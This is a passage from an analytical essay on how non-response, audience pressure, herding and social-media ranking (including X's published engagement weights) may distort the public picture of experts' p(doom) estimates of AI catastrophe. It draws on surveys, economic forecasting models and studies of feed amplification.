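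The pressure doesn't silence everyone, since Evan Hubinger stated a figure of over 10% while leading a team at Anthropic. In places where worry is normal, people may also feel pressure not to express scepticism. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that people at the leading companies, and at Anthropic in particular, work with "a religious energy". If he is right, a sceptical employee might not want to voice doubts to colleagues, and even less online. Lambert believes that many employees of these companies share Coxon's views but isn't sure whether they are a majority.

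Lack of interest is harder to document, because people who find a subject boring rarely write about why. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has no reason to campaign about it and probably has other problems to work on. A researcher might also ignore the subject without having any view on it. People who say nothing for lack of interest therefore tend to have a low estimate or no estimate, and they may account for much of the silence.

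Finally, some people describe the risk in words, which can still tell readers a good deal about their credence. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure seriously. Paul Christiano, who had published a table of probabilities in 2023, wrote in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). "Meaningful" might stand for 5% or 50%, so the new statement can't be compared with his old 22% for an AI takeover, and anyone who collects only percentages will keep using the old figure.

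### What the refusals do to the average

The effect of all this on the public picture depends on how common each reason is. Suppose that a journalist asks 100 invented experts for their p(doom):

| Response | Experts | Average credence |
|---|---|---|
| Give an honest number | 40 | 20% |
| Call the question silly | 30 | 1% |
| Stay quiet because of their employer | 10 | 40% |
| Say that nobody can know | 20 | unknown |

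The published average is 20%. If the 20 who say nobody can know really have no credence, the average among the other 80 is 15.4%, so the published figure is too high. If those 20 do have credences, the average for all 100 could in principle be anywhere from 12.3% to 32.3%.

If instead ten experts call the question silly and 30 stay quiet because of their employers, the average among the 80 rises to 25.1%, and the published 20% is too low. The 40 people who responded gave the same answers in both cases, so the journalist can't tell even the direction of the error without knowing why the others declined.

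Research on academics who use social media is of limited help. In *Political expression of academics on Twitter* (2025), Prashant Garg and Thiemo Fetzer linked the posts of nearly 100,000 scholars to their academic records. They found that American academics often differed from other American users in topics and style, but weren't necessarily more extreme in their beliefs. They add that because many academics don't use social media, those who do may have an outsized influence on how the public sees academia.

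That concern applies to p(doom) too, but the size and direction of the differences Garg and Fetzer found can't be assumed to hold there. They compared academics who post with the general public on the same platform, whereas measuring posting bias requires comparing those academics with the private beliefs of colleagues who don't post. Their data also end in 2022, before most people had heard of p(doom). In a useful study, researchers would confidentially ask a random sample of AI researchers for their p(doom), then check which of them had ever posted one.

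### Whose silence matters

Some people think the silence of most researchers doesn't matter much, because those researchers haven't engaged with the arguments for AI risk. On this view, the people who post a probability usually have, and counting everyone equally would be like polling all doctors about a rare disease that only a few have studied. Field's finding that the least worried participants knew least about basic safety concepts seems to support this.

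In a comment on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), the LessWrong user Raemon described coming to this view gradually. At first, Raemon held back because the arguments for AI risk were complicated and a clever person might make a false conclusion sound convincing. Raemon's mind changed over four years, partly because critics did respond to the arguments but often didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Raemon added that some critics now address most of the real points, though without showing that AI isn't extremely risky.

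The other side says that people who engage with a question are a self-selected group. Most philosophers of religion are theists, while most philosophers are not. This could be because people who study the arguments for God carefully find them convincing, or because believers are more likely to spend a career on them. A poll of philosophers of religion wouldn't show what philosophers in general believe, and it wouldn't settle whether God exists.

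The philosopher and economist Philip Trammell explained how this can happen in an essay that Noosphere89 quotes at length. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Those who find the arguments unconvincing leave, and those who find them promising stay to hear answers to their objections. After several rounds, most of the people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, but only people persuaded by the earlier rounds have heard them. If randomly chosen people heard all the arguments, most might remain unconvinced.

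Trammell adds that a long argument can make believers feel especially secure. Suppose an argument has five steps, each person has an 80% chance of accepting each step, and people leave at the first one they reject. Of 1,000 people who start, 800 accept the first step, 640 the second, 512 the third, 410 the fourth and 328 the fifth. Two thirds of the original group are sceptics, yet 80% of those who heard the final step are believers, and four out of five people who considered any given step accepted it. A believer could honestly report that nearly every objection seems wrong to nearly everyone who has looked into it, even though most people reject the argument as a whole.

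The conclusion could still be true, since the same thing could happen with a true claim that is hard to understand. Noosphere89 acknowledged this, saying it can be very difficult to tell a small group that is right from one fooled by a selection effect. Noosphere89 also accepted Raemon's point that bad criticism is some evidence for the arguments, but thought that selection limits how much anyone can learn from it.

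The forecasting tournament gives a partial test, because it kept people in the conversation who might otherwise have left. Superforecasters and specialists spent months trying to persuade each other, with money on offer for doing so. If the superforecasters had been sceptical only because they hadn't heard the arguments, or the specialists worried only because they had never met good critics, the debate should have brought the two groups' estimates much closer together. It didn't, and the organisers' report, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote, says that few minds changed even among the most active participants. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview.

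This counts against the claim that sceptics simply haven't engaged with the arguments. It also suggests that people's existing views matter a great deal, which makes selection into each group more important. However, the participants had volunteered, and AI in late 2022 was far weaker than it is now. Some who weren't persuaded then may have changed their minds because of events since.

Deciding whose opinion to count is also partly circular. People who consider AI doom very unlikely have little reason to spend years on it, so they don't become known as experts on it. Readers who listen only to recognised experts therefore exclude many low estimates before seeing any of them. The experts do know more about the subject, so ignoring them would be a poor solution, but their average opinion partly reflects who chose to become an expert.

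The forecaster Nuño Sempere has applied the same reasoning to the arguments themselves. Sempere observes that a small and capable community has spent years developing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and that no community has put comparable effort into finding arguments that it isn't. A neuroscientist or an engineer who finds the case unconvincing usually returns to other work without writing a detailed rebuttal. A newcomer who compares the two sides will therefore find a large, polished literature arguing that AI is dangerous and only scattered, often hasty objections to it. That imbalance would exist even if much stronger objections were possible. Sempere put the chance of doom at around 10% and was objecting to estimates like 80%.

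Defenders of the higher estimates reply that we would also expect many arguments for AI risk if the risk were real, so the imbalance doesn't by itself show bias. They add that people have had time to find the most important considerations on both sides, so new arguments probably matter less than the early ones did. They also say that readers can judge the arguments for themselves, regardless of who wrote them. That is true of existing arguments, but Sempere is also worried about arguments that nobody has written.

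Industry funding could eventually reduce the imbalance. Fossil-fuel companies had a reason to fund arguments against action on climate change, and AI companies facing strict regulation would have a similar reason to fund arguments that extinction is unlikely. Readers would then see more sceptical work, but the companies would have chosen its writers for their conclusions.

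## How an audience changes the number a person gives

People who state a p(doom) may give a different number from the one they believe, which is a reporting shift. A researcher who privately thinks 30% might say 10% to a journalist and 40% to friends who work on AI safety.

### Pressure to go lower or higher

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI, suggested several pressures that could keep high estimates out of public view. People sound like sober scientists if they call a strange new danger unlikely but worth attention, and like doomsday prophets if they call it likely. Bensinger thought this pressure had also led many scientists and institutions to understate the risk of COVID-19 in early 2020. Researchers may also worry that a frightening number will cause a panic, which could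 produce bad laws or encourage a race to build AI first, or they may only worry that others will accuse them of causing a panic. People also have to defend a view more often the further it is from the assumption that life will carry on as usual.

Each of these could make a worried person keep quiet or state a lower number. Another participant in the discussion had noticed themselves stating lower numbers. After two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high probabilities, this person realised that they had unintentionally given lower chances of AI transforming the world within ten years than they usually would. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns the arrival of powerful AI rather than doom, but it suggests that people can lower their number without meaning to mislead anyone.

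A person's employer can also influence the number they give. Jacob Coxon, for example, alleges that AI executives soften their words in public. In economics, Takatoshi Ito found in 1990 that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) looked for the same bias in forecasts of economic growth and found little sign of it. The paper notes that this may be because growth doesn't divide firms into winners and losers as clearly as an exchange rate divides importers from exporters. Extinction is about as bad for an AI company as for anyone else, so wishful thinking would lower its employees' estimates. But a company might also benefit if its product sounded powerful enough to be dangerous, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

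Other pressures push numbers up. Laster and colleagues describe a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the desktop card index, in which a forecaster becomes known as a permanent optimist or pessimist and journalists call whenever they want an extreme view, whether or not the forecasts come true. In a community where most people are worried, someone can also give a high number to show that they belong, as King suspected. People who work on a danger have a reason to think it is large. Michael Aird, a researcher who kept a database of existential risk estimates, acknowledged that higher numbers made his own work on AI seem more important.

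Moving towards other people's views can improve an estimate. Hinton gives a lower number once he allows for other people's opinions, and the lower number may well be more accurate. But an outsider who sees two researchers converge on 10% can't tell whether they learned from each other or were afraid to stand out.

Reporting shift changes the average much more when it affects people with high credences. In the first invented example, the 53 posts averaged 24.1%, while the true average among the experts was 8.2%. If the posters who believed 20% or 60% had each halved their number, the posts would have averaged 12.8%. If the posters who believed 1% or 5% had done so instead, the average would have been 23.4%. Halving the high numbers offsets much of the bias from worried experts' overrepresentation among posters, so the public average ends up closer to the true one than if everyone had reported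 honestly.

### What economists know about public forecasts

Economists have studied similar pressures for decades, because many businesses and researchers rely on published forecasts of growth and inflation. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers sometimes copy each other's investments and ignore what they privately know. This wastes information, but it makes sense for managers who want to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that good managers tend to receive similar information, so a manager who disagrees with the others looks like a bad one. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on the paper, showed that managers in this model would usually copy each other even without that assumption.

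If AI researchers behave in the same way, someone who believes the probability is 40% but hears respected colleagues say 10% may say 10% too. Ten matching posts might then reflect the independent judgement of only one or two people. Herding would also make each community look more united than it is. If members of worried communities raised their stated numbers to match their peers, while members of sceptical ones lowered theirs, the communities would look further apart than they are.

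In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compared this wish for a good reputation with the wish to win a contest. In their model, a forecaster combines what everybody already expects with a private analysis. If everybody expects growth of 2%, the forecaster's own analysis points to 6%, and the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is the midpoint, 4%.

Now suppose the forecaster wants to seem well informed and the audience takes forecasts at face value. If the forecaster says 4%, the audience will infer that the private analysis pointed to 6%, and will later compare that 6% with actual growth. The forecaster expects growth of about 4%, so the analysis would probably look poor. If the forecaster says 3% instead, the audience will infer that the analysis pointed to 4%. The forecaster therefore gives a number too close to what everybody already expected.

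A contest reverses the incentive because the prize goes to whoever is closest. Most forecasters predict growth fairly near 2%, so few will have predicted unusually high growth if it occurs. A forecaster who predicts a little above 4% is slightly less likely to be right but will have fewer rivals for the prize if growth is that high.

In the general case, let *τ* be the precision (one divided by the variance) of the private analysis and *ν* the precision of the shared expectation. The table gives the weight the forecaster puts on the private analysis.

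| Forecaster's aim | Weight on private analysis | Weight if *τ* = *ν* | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *τ* / (*τ* + *ν*) | 0.50 | 4.0% |
| Reputation with a trusting audience | (*τ* / (*τ* + *ν*))² | 0.25 | 3.0% |
| Winning a contest with many rivals | (√(*τ*² + 4*τν*) − *τ*) / 2*ν* | 0.62 | 4.5% |

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when an audience is sophisticated enough to recognize that forecasters shade their numbers, forecasts become vaguer rather than too conservative, because no forecaster can convincingly reveal everything they know. In one version of their model, the forecaster can convey only whether growth will be high or low.

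Laster and colleagues show that competition for publicity can create the appearance of disagreement where none exists. In their model, all forecasters agree on the probability *f*(*x*) of each outcome *x*. Their expected pay is

*w* − *s*(*μ* − *x*)² + *bP* *f*(*x*) / *n*(*x*),

where *w* is a base wage, *μ* is the average outcome they expect, *P* is the value of the publicity for being right, and *n*(*x*) is the number of forecasters who share it. The numbers *s* and *b* measure how much an employer cares about accuracy and publicity.

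Forecasters with the same beliefs all predict *μ* if only accuracy matters, but they spread out in proportion to the probabilities if only publicity matters. Suppose that 100 forecasters all see a 70% chance of 2% growth, a 20% chance of 3% and a 10% chance of 1%. If only publicity matters, 70 of them will predict 2%, 20 will predict 3% and ten will predict 1%. Nobody can gain by switching, because each already expects one hundredth of the prize. A reader would see three groups that seem to disagree, although all 100 forecasters believe the same thing.

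Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 growth forecasts published in the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasters, who sell their services under their own names, to care most about publicity, and industrial corporations, which use forecasts for planning, to care most about accuracy. The independents' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for the corporations'. But the type of employer explained 10% of the variation, and the evidence that independents departed from the consensus to get publicity is indirect, since they may also differ in their methods or confidence.

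Career stage also seems to matter. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters made more radical and less accurate predictions as they became older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, his data covered 118 economists and 15 economic models in Business Week's year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992. If AI researchers are similar, the best-known will be the most willing to state unusual numbers, high or low. Their numbers are also the most likely to be repeated.

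### Why a forecast of doom is different

The contest models depend on a prize for being right, which doesn't exist for p(doom). Economic forecasters usually find out within a year or two who was right. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to credit the person who said 90%. If it doesn't, someone who said 30% can fairly reply that survival was always the more likely outcome. A high number with a near deadline can become embarrassing once the deadline passes, but many posted estimates have no deadline.

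Without a prize, there is also less reason to trust the average p(doom) estimate. In Laster and colleagues' model, when too many forecasters predict high growth, some can gain by switching to a low forecast, where they would share the publicity with fewer people. This keeps the average roughly unbiased even though individuals exaggerate, and in the economists' data the consensus did better than all but one of 38 regular forecasters. Nobody has a similar incentive to fill a gap in the range of p(doom) estimates, so the average can stay biased if most people who exaggerate do so in the same direction.

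An audience has to judge a p(doom) before the outcome is known, by whether it sounds sensible or insightful. Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss two economic models of this kind of judgement, which reach different conclusions. In Prendergast and Stole's model, managers know their own ability and exaggerate to show it, because a talented manager's views will more often differ from what everybody expects. In Brandenburger and Polak's, the stock market judges an investment before its results are known, and managers lean towards the conservative choice. A bold p(doom) could similarly make someone look like an unusually knowledgeable expert or a crank, depending on the audience.

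People who state a p(doom) also often care what others do about it. They have a reason to state a higher number if they want an international treaty on AI, or a lower one if they fear heavy regulation. Ottaviani and Sørensen deliberately left such "partisan" forecasters out of their main model, in which forecasters have no stake in the decisions that follow and can't affect the outcome. A warning that persuades people to prevent the disaster may even look wrong afterward. The economic research is good evidence that audiences change forecasts, but it can't show whether they push p(doom) up or down.

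### Two surveys of people who study AI risk

The closest thing to a direct test came from Bensinger, the commenter mentioned earlier who believed that at least 80% of specialists put the risk above 10%. In May 2021 he sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, he said he had received 44 responses and invited readers to guess the results before he published them without names.

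The first question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research. The mean answer was about 30% and the median was 20%. The second question was how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The mean was about 40% and the median was 30%. Individual answers ranged from 2% or lower to over 95%.

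Bensinger's 2017 prediction failed. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of the organisations his prediction covered, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on the first question. He thought views might have shifted since 2017, but he also said the result cast some doubt on his prediction. The survey therefore weakens his earlier claim that specialists were much more worried than published figures suggested.

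Even so, the high answers surprised Aird. Compared with the estimates in his database, the survey ranked about fourth highest out of roughly 15. He expected an average of 44 people to be near the middle, because many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. A result would land in the top four about a quarter of the time by chance alone, so the ranking isn't remarkable on its own.

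Bensinger initially guessed that optimists had been more likely to state a number in public, which would be a selection effect. He also suggested that people felt pressure not to give high-sounding probabilities. If they responded by stating lower ones, this would shift the reported numbers downward. He added that chance could have played a part, since few people had given public numbers, and if the first happened to be optimists, they might have encouraged other optimists to follow.

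Aird replied that if people understate their views in public, anonymous surveys in general should give higher numbers. But three earlier anonymous surveys had notably lower averages than Bensinger's: a 2008 conference survey, Grace's first survey of AI researchers and a survey from August 2020. He thought it more likely that something unusual about Bensinger's survey had attracted worried people or encouraged high answers.

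The 2020 survey is the most useful comparison because the two groups overlapped. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran it, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

| | Bensinger, second question | Carlier, Clarke and Schuett |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2021 | August 2020 |
| People invited | About 117 | 135 |
| Responses | 44 (38%) | 75 (56%) |
| Outcome | A drastically less valuable future because AI systems don't do what their deployers want | An existential catastrophe due to AI, including through misuse |
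| Form of answer | Any number | A choice from a list |
| MIRI staff among those who gave an employer | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |
| Mean | 40% | 23% |
| Median | 30% | 10% |

The 2020 question covered more causes of disaster, so on that basis its answers should have been higher. They were much lower.

MIRI's larger share of Bensinger's responses explains some of the gap. Its five identified staff gave a mean of 80% on his second question. Without them, the mean falls from 40% to about 35%, which removes 5 of the 17 points between the surveys. Some of the 17 people who didn't name an employer may also have worked at MIRI. Excluding all of them too lowers the mean to 28%, still higher than the other survey's 23%, but this also discards many people who probably worked elsewhere.

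Wording probably mattered too. A future can be drastically less valuable than it could have been and still be very good. One of Bensinger's respondents, who gave 20% to both questions, was unsure whether to count a future that was far better than the present but could have been better still, and chose a number between the two readings. Another gave 50% to the second question but said it would be more like 15% on a narrower reading. "Existential catastrophe" sounds worse, and some people may have taken it to mean extinction even though the 2020 survey defined it more broadly.

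The 2020 survey offered 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, with the lowest listed first. Bensinger thought this could make low answers seem more normal. His own survey could have had the opposite effect. The public didn't see respondents' names, but Bensinger was still an audience, and many respondents would have known that he considered the risk high. Some had been following the online argument that led to the survey.

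The two surveys therefore can't establish whether people understate p(doom) in public. Both published their answers without names, yet their medians differ by a factor of three, and the effect of speaking publicly could easily be smaller than that. If Aird had compared the public estimates only with the 2020 survey's median of 10%, the public estimates would not have looked nearly as low. The evidence is consistent with people who work on AI risk lowering their public estimates somewhat or not at all. It is even weaker evidence about AI researchers in general, who face different audiences.

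Public and anonymous estimates come from different people, so even a clear gap between them wouldn't show whether people change their number for an audience or whether those who post publicly hold different views. Researchers could test this better by telling a random half of participants that their answers would appear under their names and promising the other half anonymity. Nobody seems to have done this for p(doom).

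Anonymity may not remove the incentives that shape named economic forecasts. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test of named forecasts on an anonymous survey and got results that contradicted his. Stark thought a difference in how the two surveys worked could explain both results, so the contradiction may not mean that forecasters stop posturing when nobody knows who they are. Ottaviani and Sørensen took his analysis as evidence that anonymous forecasters face similar incentives to named ones.

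Gemmi and Valchev (2023) suggest in *Biased Surveys* that participants in the anonymous survey, for convenience, submit the same forecasts they publish elsewhere under their own names. They found that these forecasts gave too little weight to information everybody had, as we would expect from people trying to stand out. They found no such pattern in the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay private for five years. Using a model of these incentives, they estimated that forecasters' true beliefs were 20% to 80% less spread out than their stated forecasts.

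Similarly, a researcher who has already posted a p(doom) of 20% may well repeat that number in an anonymous survey, out of habit or a wish to be consistent, even if they adjusted it for their audience when they first posted it. Anonymity is more likely to produce a candid answer from someone who has never stated a number in public.

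## How follower counts and feed ranking decide which estimates are seen

Two researchers can post the same p(doom) on the same day, and one post may reach a thousand times as many people as the other. The difference depends on how many followers each researcher has, how the platform ranks posts, and who shares them. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so it is possible to trace a post there step by step.

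### From a post to its readers

X has two main timelines. "Following" shows posts from accounts the reader has chosen, newest first. "For You" adds posts from strangers and, according to X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, narrows roughly 500 million posts a day down to a handful. X (2026) described the For You procedure alongside code it released in May:

1. X collects recent posts from accounts the reader follows, and searches the rest of the platform for posts that match the reader's past behaviour.
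2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen and posts from accounts the reader has blocked or muted.
3. An AI model predicts how likely this reader is to like, reply to, repost or share each remaining post, and how likely they are to mute or block its author or report it.
4. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, so that score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ).
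5. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts those of posts by strangers, and shows the highest-scoring posts after a final check for spam and violence.

X released a fuller version of the code in August 2026, saying that it wanted people to be able to check whether the platform was limiting their reach, as Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) reports. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial guide whose writer used AI to read this code, says that the process starts with a few thousand posts and ends with 35. Social Media Today gives these approximate weights:

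| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43 |
| Mute the author | −59 |
| Report | −234 |

These numbers multiply predictions about what one reader will do, not counts of what other people have already done. The popular claim that a single report cancels 468 likes is therefore a misreading.

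Suppose a reader's feed has room for one of two posts, one saying "about 3%, very unsure" and the other "at least 60%". The ranking model predicts a 2% chance that the reader will like each post, a 0.2% chance of a reply to the first and a 1% chance of a reply to the second. With likes weighted at 0.5 and replies at 5, the first post scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 5 = 0.020 and the second scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.060, so the feed shows the second. If the model also predicts a 0.1% chance that the reader will mark the second post "not interested", that post's score drops by 0.043 to 0.017, and the feed shows the first instead.

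According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. With the same engagement probabilities, the 3% post then scores 0.050 and the 60% post scores 0.167. An alarming estimate could therefore rank below a moderate one in most feeds but well above it in the feeds of the poster's mutual followers.

Those probabilities are invented, and outsiders can't look up the real ones because the model X released in May was a small version. The weights also keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X user Mick's AI-assisted reading of the code from early December 2026, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72. Faults can also change what people see. In July, MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that X had fixed one that may have filled feeds with accounts people didn't follow.

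Even accurate ranking weights can be a poor guide to reach, because a higher score helps only if it lifts a post above its competitors in a particular feed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the code Twitter first published in March 2023 multiplied the scores of paying users' posts by two to four. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) examined feeds from February 2023, when the algorithm was probably the same or very similar, and found that paying accounts were no more visible than unverified ones after adjusting for other differences.

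Readers can then spread a post further. Suppose that 1,000 people initially see each of two posts, and that every repost shows a post to 250 new people. If 0.2% of viewers repost the first, those 1,000 views lead to 500 more, which lead to another 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. If 0.36% repost the second, each round is 90% as large as the one before, and the total is 10,000. In general, with *V* initial views, a repost rate *r* and *m* new viewers per repost,

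total views = *V* / (1 − *rm*), as long as *rm* is less than 1.

The second post reaches five times the audience with a repost rate less than twice as high. In practice, chains of reposts end sooner because people's audiences overlap. X also multiplies the score of a repost by 0.75, even when the reader follows the person who reposted it.

A quotation by a larger account can matter more than all of this. If a researcher with 2,000 followers posts 3%, someone with 500,000 followers might quote the post to ridicule it. If a tenth of each account's followers see its post, 200 people see the researcher's own post and 50,000 see the ridicule. Quotations have the same weight as replies, and the published formula has no separate term for whether the person quoting agrees.

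### A few accounts write most of the posts

In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, 90 put their p(doom) at 5% and post it once, while 10 put theirs at 40% and mention it in 30 posts each over a year. The experts' average estimate is 8.5%, but the average across their posts is 31.9%, because the ten wrote 300 of the 390 posts. Every expert posted, so the distortion comes entirely from repetition.

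A list compiler can remove this error by counting each person once, but someone scrolling through a feed is unlikely to keep count. X's penalty for repeated posts helps a little. In the August code, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts never keep less than 25%. This limits someone who posts eight times in a morning more than someone who posts every day.

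The imbalance is much larger in political discussion than in the example. In an article quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel wrote that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* that such imbalances make the norms people see online more extreme than those offline. This can cause pluralistic ignorance, where people misjudge what others around them think. People in a moderate majority may then believe they are in the minority.

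Robertson and colleagues' paper is a review of research from political science, psychology and cognitive science, and it doesn't cover p(doom). Its argument depends on the most active people also being unusually extreme. If the ten busiest experts in the example had the same mix of beliefs as everyone else, their 300 posts would be repetitive but wouldn't shift the average. It seems plausible that the people who post most about p(doom) have unusually extreme views, though their estimates could be very high or very low.

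### A few posts get most of the views

Suppose ten experts each post one estimate. Nine say 5% and get 1,000 views each, while the tenth, who is famous, says 50% and gets 91,000. The experts' average is 9.5%, but the average weighted by views is 46%. If the famous expert had said 1%, the weighted average would have been 1.4%. Unequal audiences make the public picture depend heavily on what a few people happen to believe, but they bias it in a consistent direction only if fame is correlated with higher or lower estimates.

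Efstratiou and colleagues measured how ranking affects this concentration. They used ranked and chronological Twitter feeds that another team had collected simultaneously from 806 Americans on a survey panel in February 2023. Left-leaning participants outnumbered right-leaning ones by about three to one, so Efstratiou's team matched 188 from each side by traits such as age and education.

| Among the 376 matched participants | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
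|---|---|---|
| Different accounts that appeared | 22,900 | 11,800 |
| Concentration of exposure (1 is the maximum) | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Participants who saw Elon Musk's account | 94 | 179 |
| Participants who saw the US president's account | 74 | 68 |

Ranking roughly halved the number of accounts and nearly doubled the concentration. Musk, who owned the platform, was already the most widely seen person in the chronological feeds, and ranking almost doubled the number of participants who saw his posts. Accounts that he replied to or retweeted also tended to gain. The New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds but not in the ranked ones.

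X has since rebuilt its ranking system, which now gives unknown authors some help. By Mick's reading, X may show a new post from an account with fewer than 50,000 followers to people who don't follow it, at around the sixteenth place in their feeds. That could help a little-known researcher's estimate reach more people, though the post still has to attract early likes to be chosen.

### When well-connected people hold a rare view

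People can badly misjudge how common a view is even if every account posts once and every follower sees every post. Suppose that two of ten researchers think AI doom is likely, and that the other eight each follow those two and one other member of the eight. Each of the eight sees posts from three researchers, two of whom think doom is likely. All eight would conclude that most researchers think so, although only 20% do.

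Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) named this effect in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* and traced it to the friendship paradox, the fact that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Popular people appear in many others' circles, so their beliefs look more common than they are. The illusion can also make people too calm. If the two popular researchers thought doom was absurd and the other eight were privately worried, each of the eight would see mostly dismissal and might feel alone in worrying.

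The formula for uneven posting also gives the bias in the average, with follower counts replacing posting rates. Here the two worried researchers have eight followers each, and the other eight researchers average one each. Worried researchers therefore receive 16 of the 24 follows, or 67%, which is 47 percentage points more than their 20% share of the group.

An average like this can come from a handful of people with very unusual circles. The majority illusion is stronger because it affects what many individuals see. Lerman (2024), in *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks*, explains that the strong friendship paradox, in which most of your friends have more friends than you do, depends both on a few very popular people and on how people with many and few connections link to one another. *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks* (2025) finds that the illusion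 is stronger when people have very unequal numbers of connections, when links mostly join popular people to unpopular ones, and when the trait is more common among the popular.

The illusion disappears if people follow widely enough. If each of the eight followed everyone else in the group, they would see nine opinions, two of them worried, or 22%. Researchers who follow hundreds of colleagues are less exposed to the illusion than those who follow only the field's celebrities. Nobody seems to have mapped who follows whom among AI researchers and compared that with their probability estimates. Well-known researchers such as Hinton and LeCun disagree, so different circles could also have opposite illusions.

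### Evidence on what ranking favours

Smitha Milli's team, which collected the 2023 feeds, also asked participants about individual tweets. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), they found that tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger scores followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets also expressed more sadness (by 0.22 standard deviations) and anxiety (by 0.23), and made people feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

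People rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated the political ones 0.18 lower. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely people were to react to them, which isn't always a good guide to what they want to read. A p(doom) estimate that irritates thousands of people could reach a wide audience in the same way.

Newer evidence from X suggests that disagreement makes posts more visible. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared their For You feeds with their Following feeds. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that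 users engage more with posts they disagree with, and that the algorithm treats this engagement as interest.

If beliefs about AI work like values, sceptics would see many alarming estimates and worried people would see many dismissive ones. Each side might then overestimate how extreme the other is. But a belief about the probability of extinction is quite different from a value like humility, and someone who thinks an estimate is wrong may scroll past it.

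The largest experiment, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), found no evidence that ranking amplified extreme political groups, as Efstratiou and colleagues point out. Twitter's staff and outside academics compared accounts that had ranked feeds with a randomly chosen group of nearly two million active accounts that the company had kept on chronological feeds. They found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones.

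That result doesn't contradict the findings on anger, because someone can be furious about a moderate position or calm about an extreme one. In the February 2023 data, right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones, but the difference disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for attention from Musk, verification and posting style, including how agitating the posts were. The study compared existing accounts, so it can't show that agitation caused the gains. It suggests, though, that the tone of a p(doom) post could matter more than the number in it, so an angry post giving 2% might spread further than a sober explanation of 60%.

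In the matched 2023 sample, people's choices of whom to follow seem to have sorted them by political leaning more than the ranking algorithm did. Participants who saw the same accounts were more likely to share a political leaning in the chronological feed (correlation 0.15) than in the ranked one (0.06). A worried reader who switches to the Following timeline would avoid the ranking but might see even fewer sceptics.

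### Whether the most visible people know the most

Unequal attention would matter less if it went to the people who understood the danger best. Researchers studying two other scientific disputes reached different conclusions about who gets attention.

*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with 386 highly cited climate scientists. In a search of about 100,000 media articles, the contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists, although the scientists had far greater standing in the research literature. In a smaller set of mainstream outlets, the contrarians' lead was only 1%.

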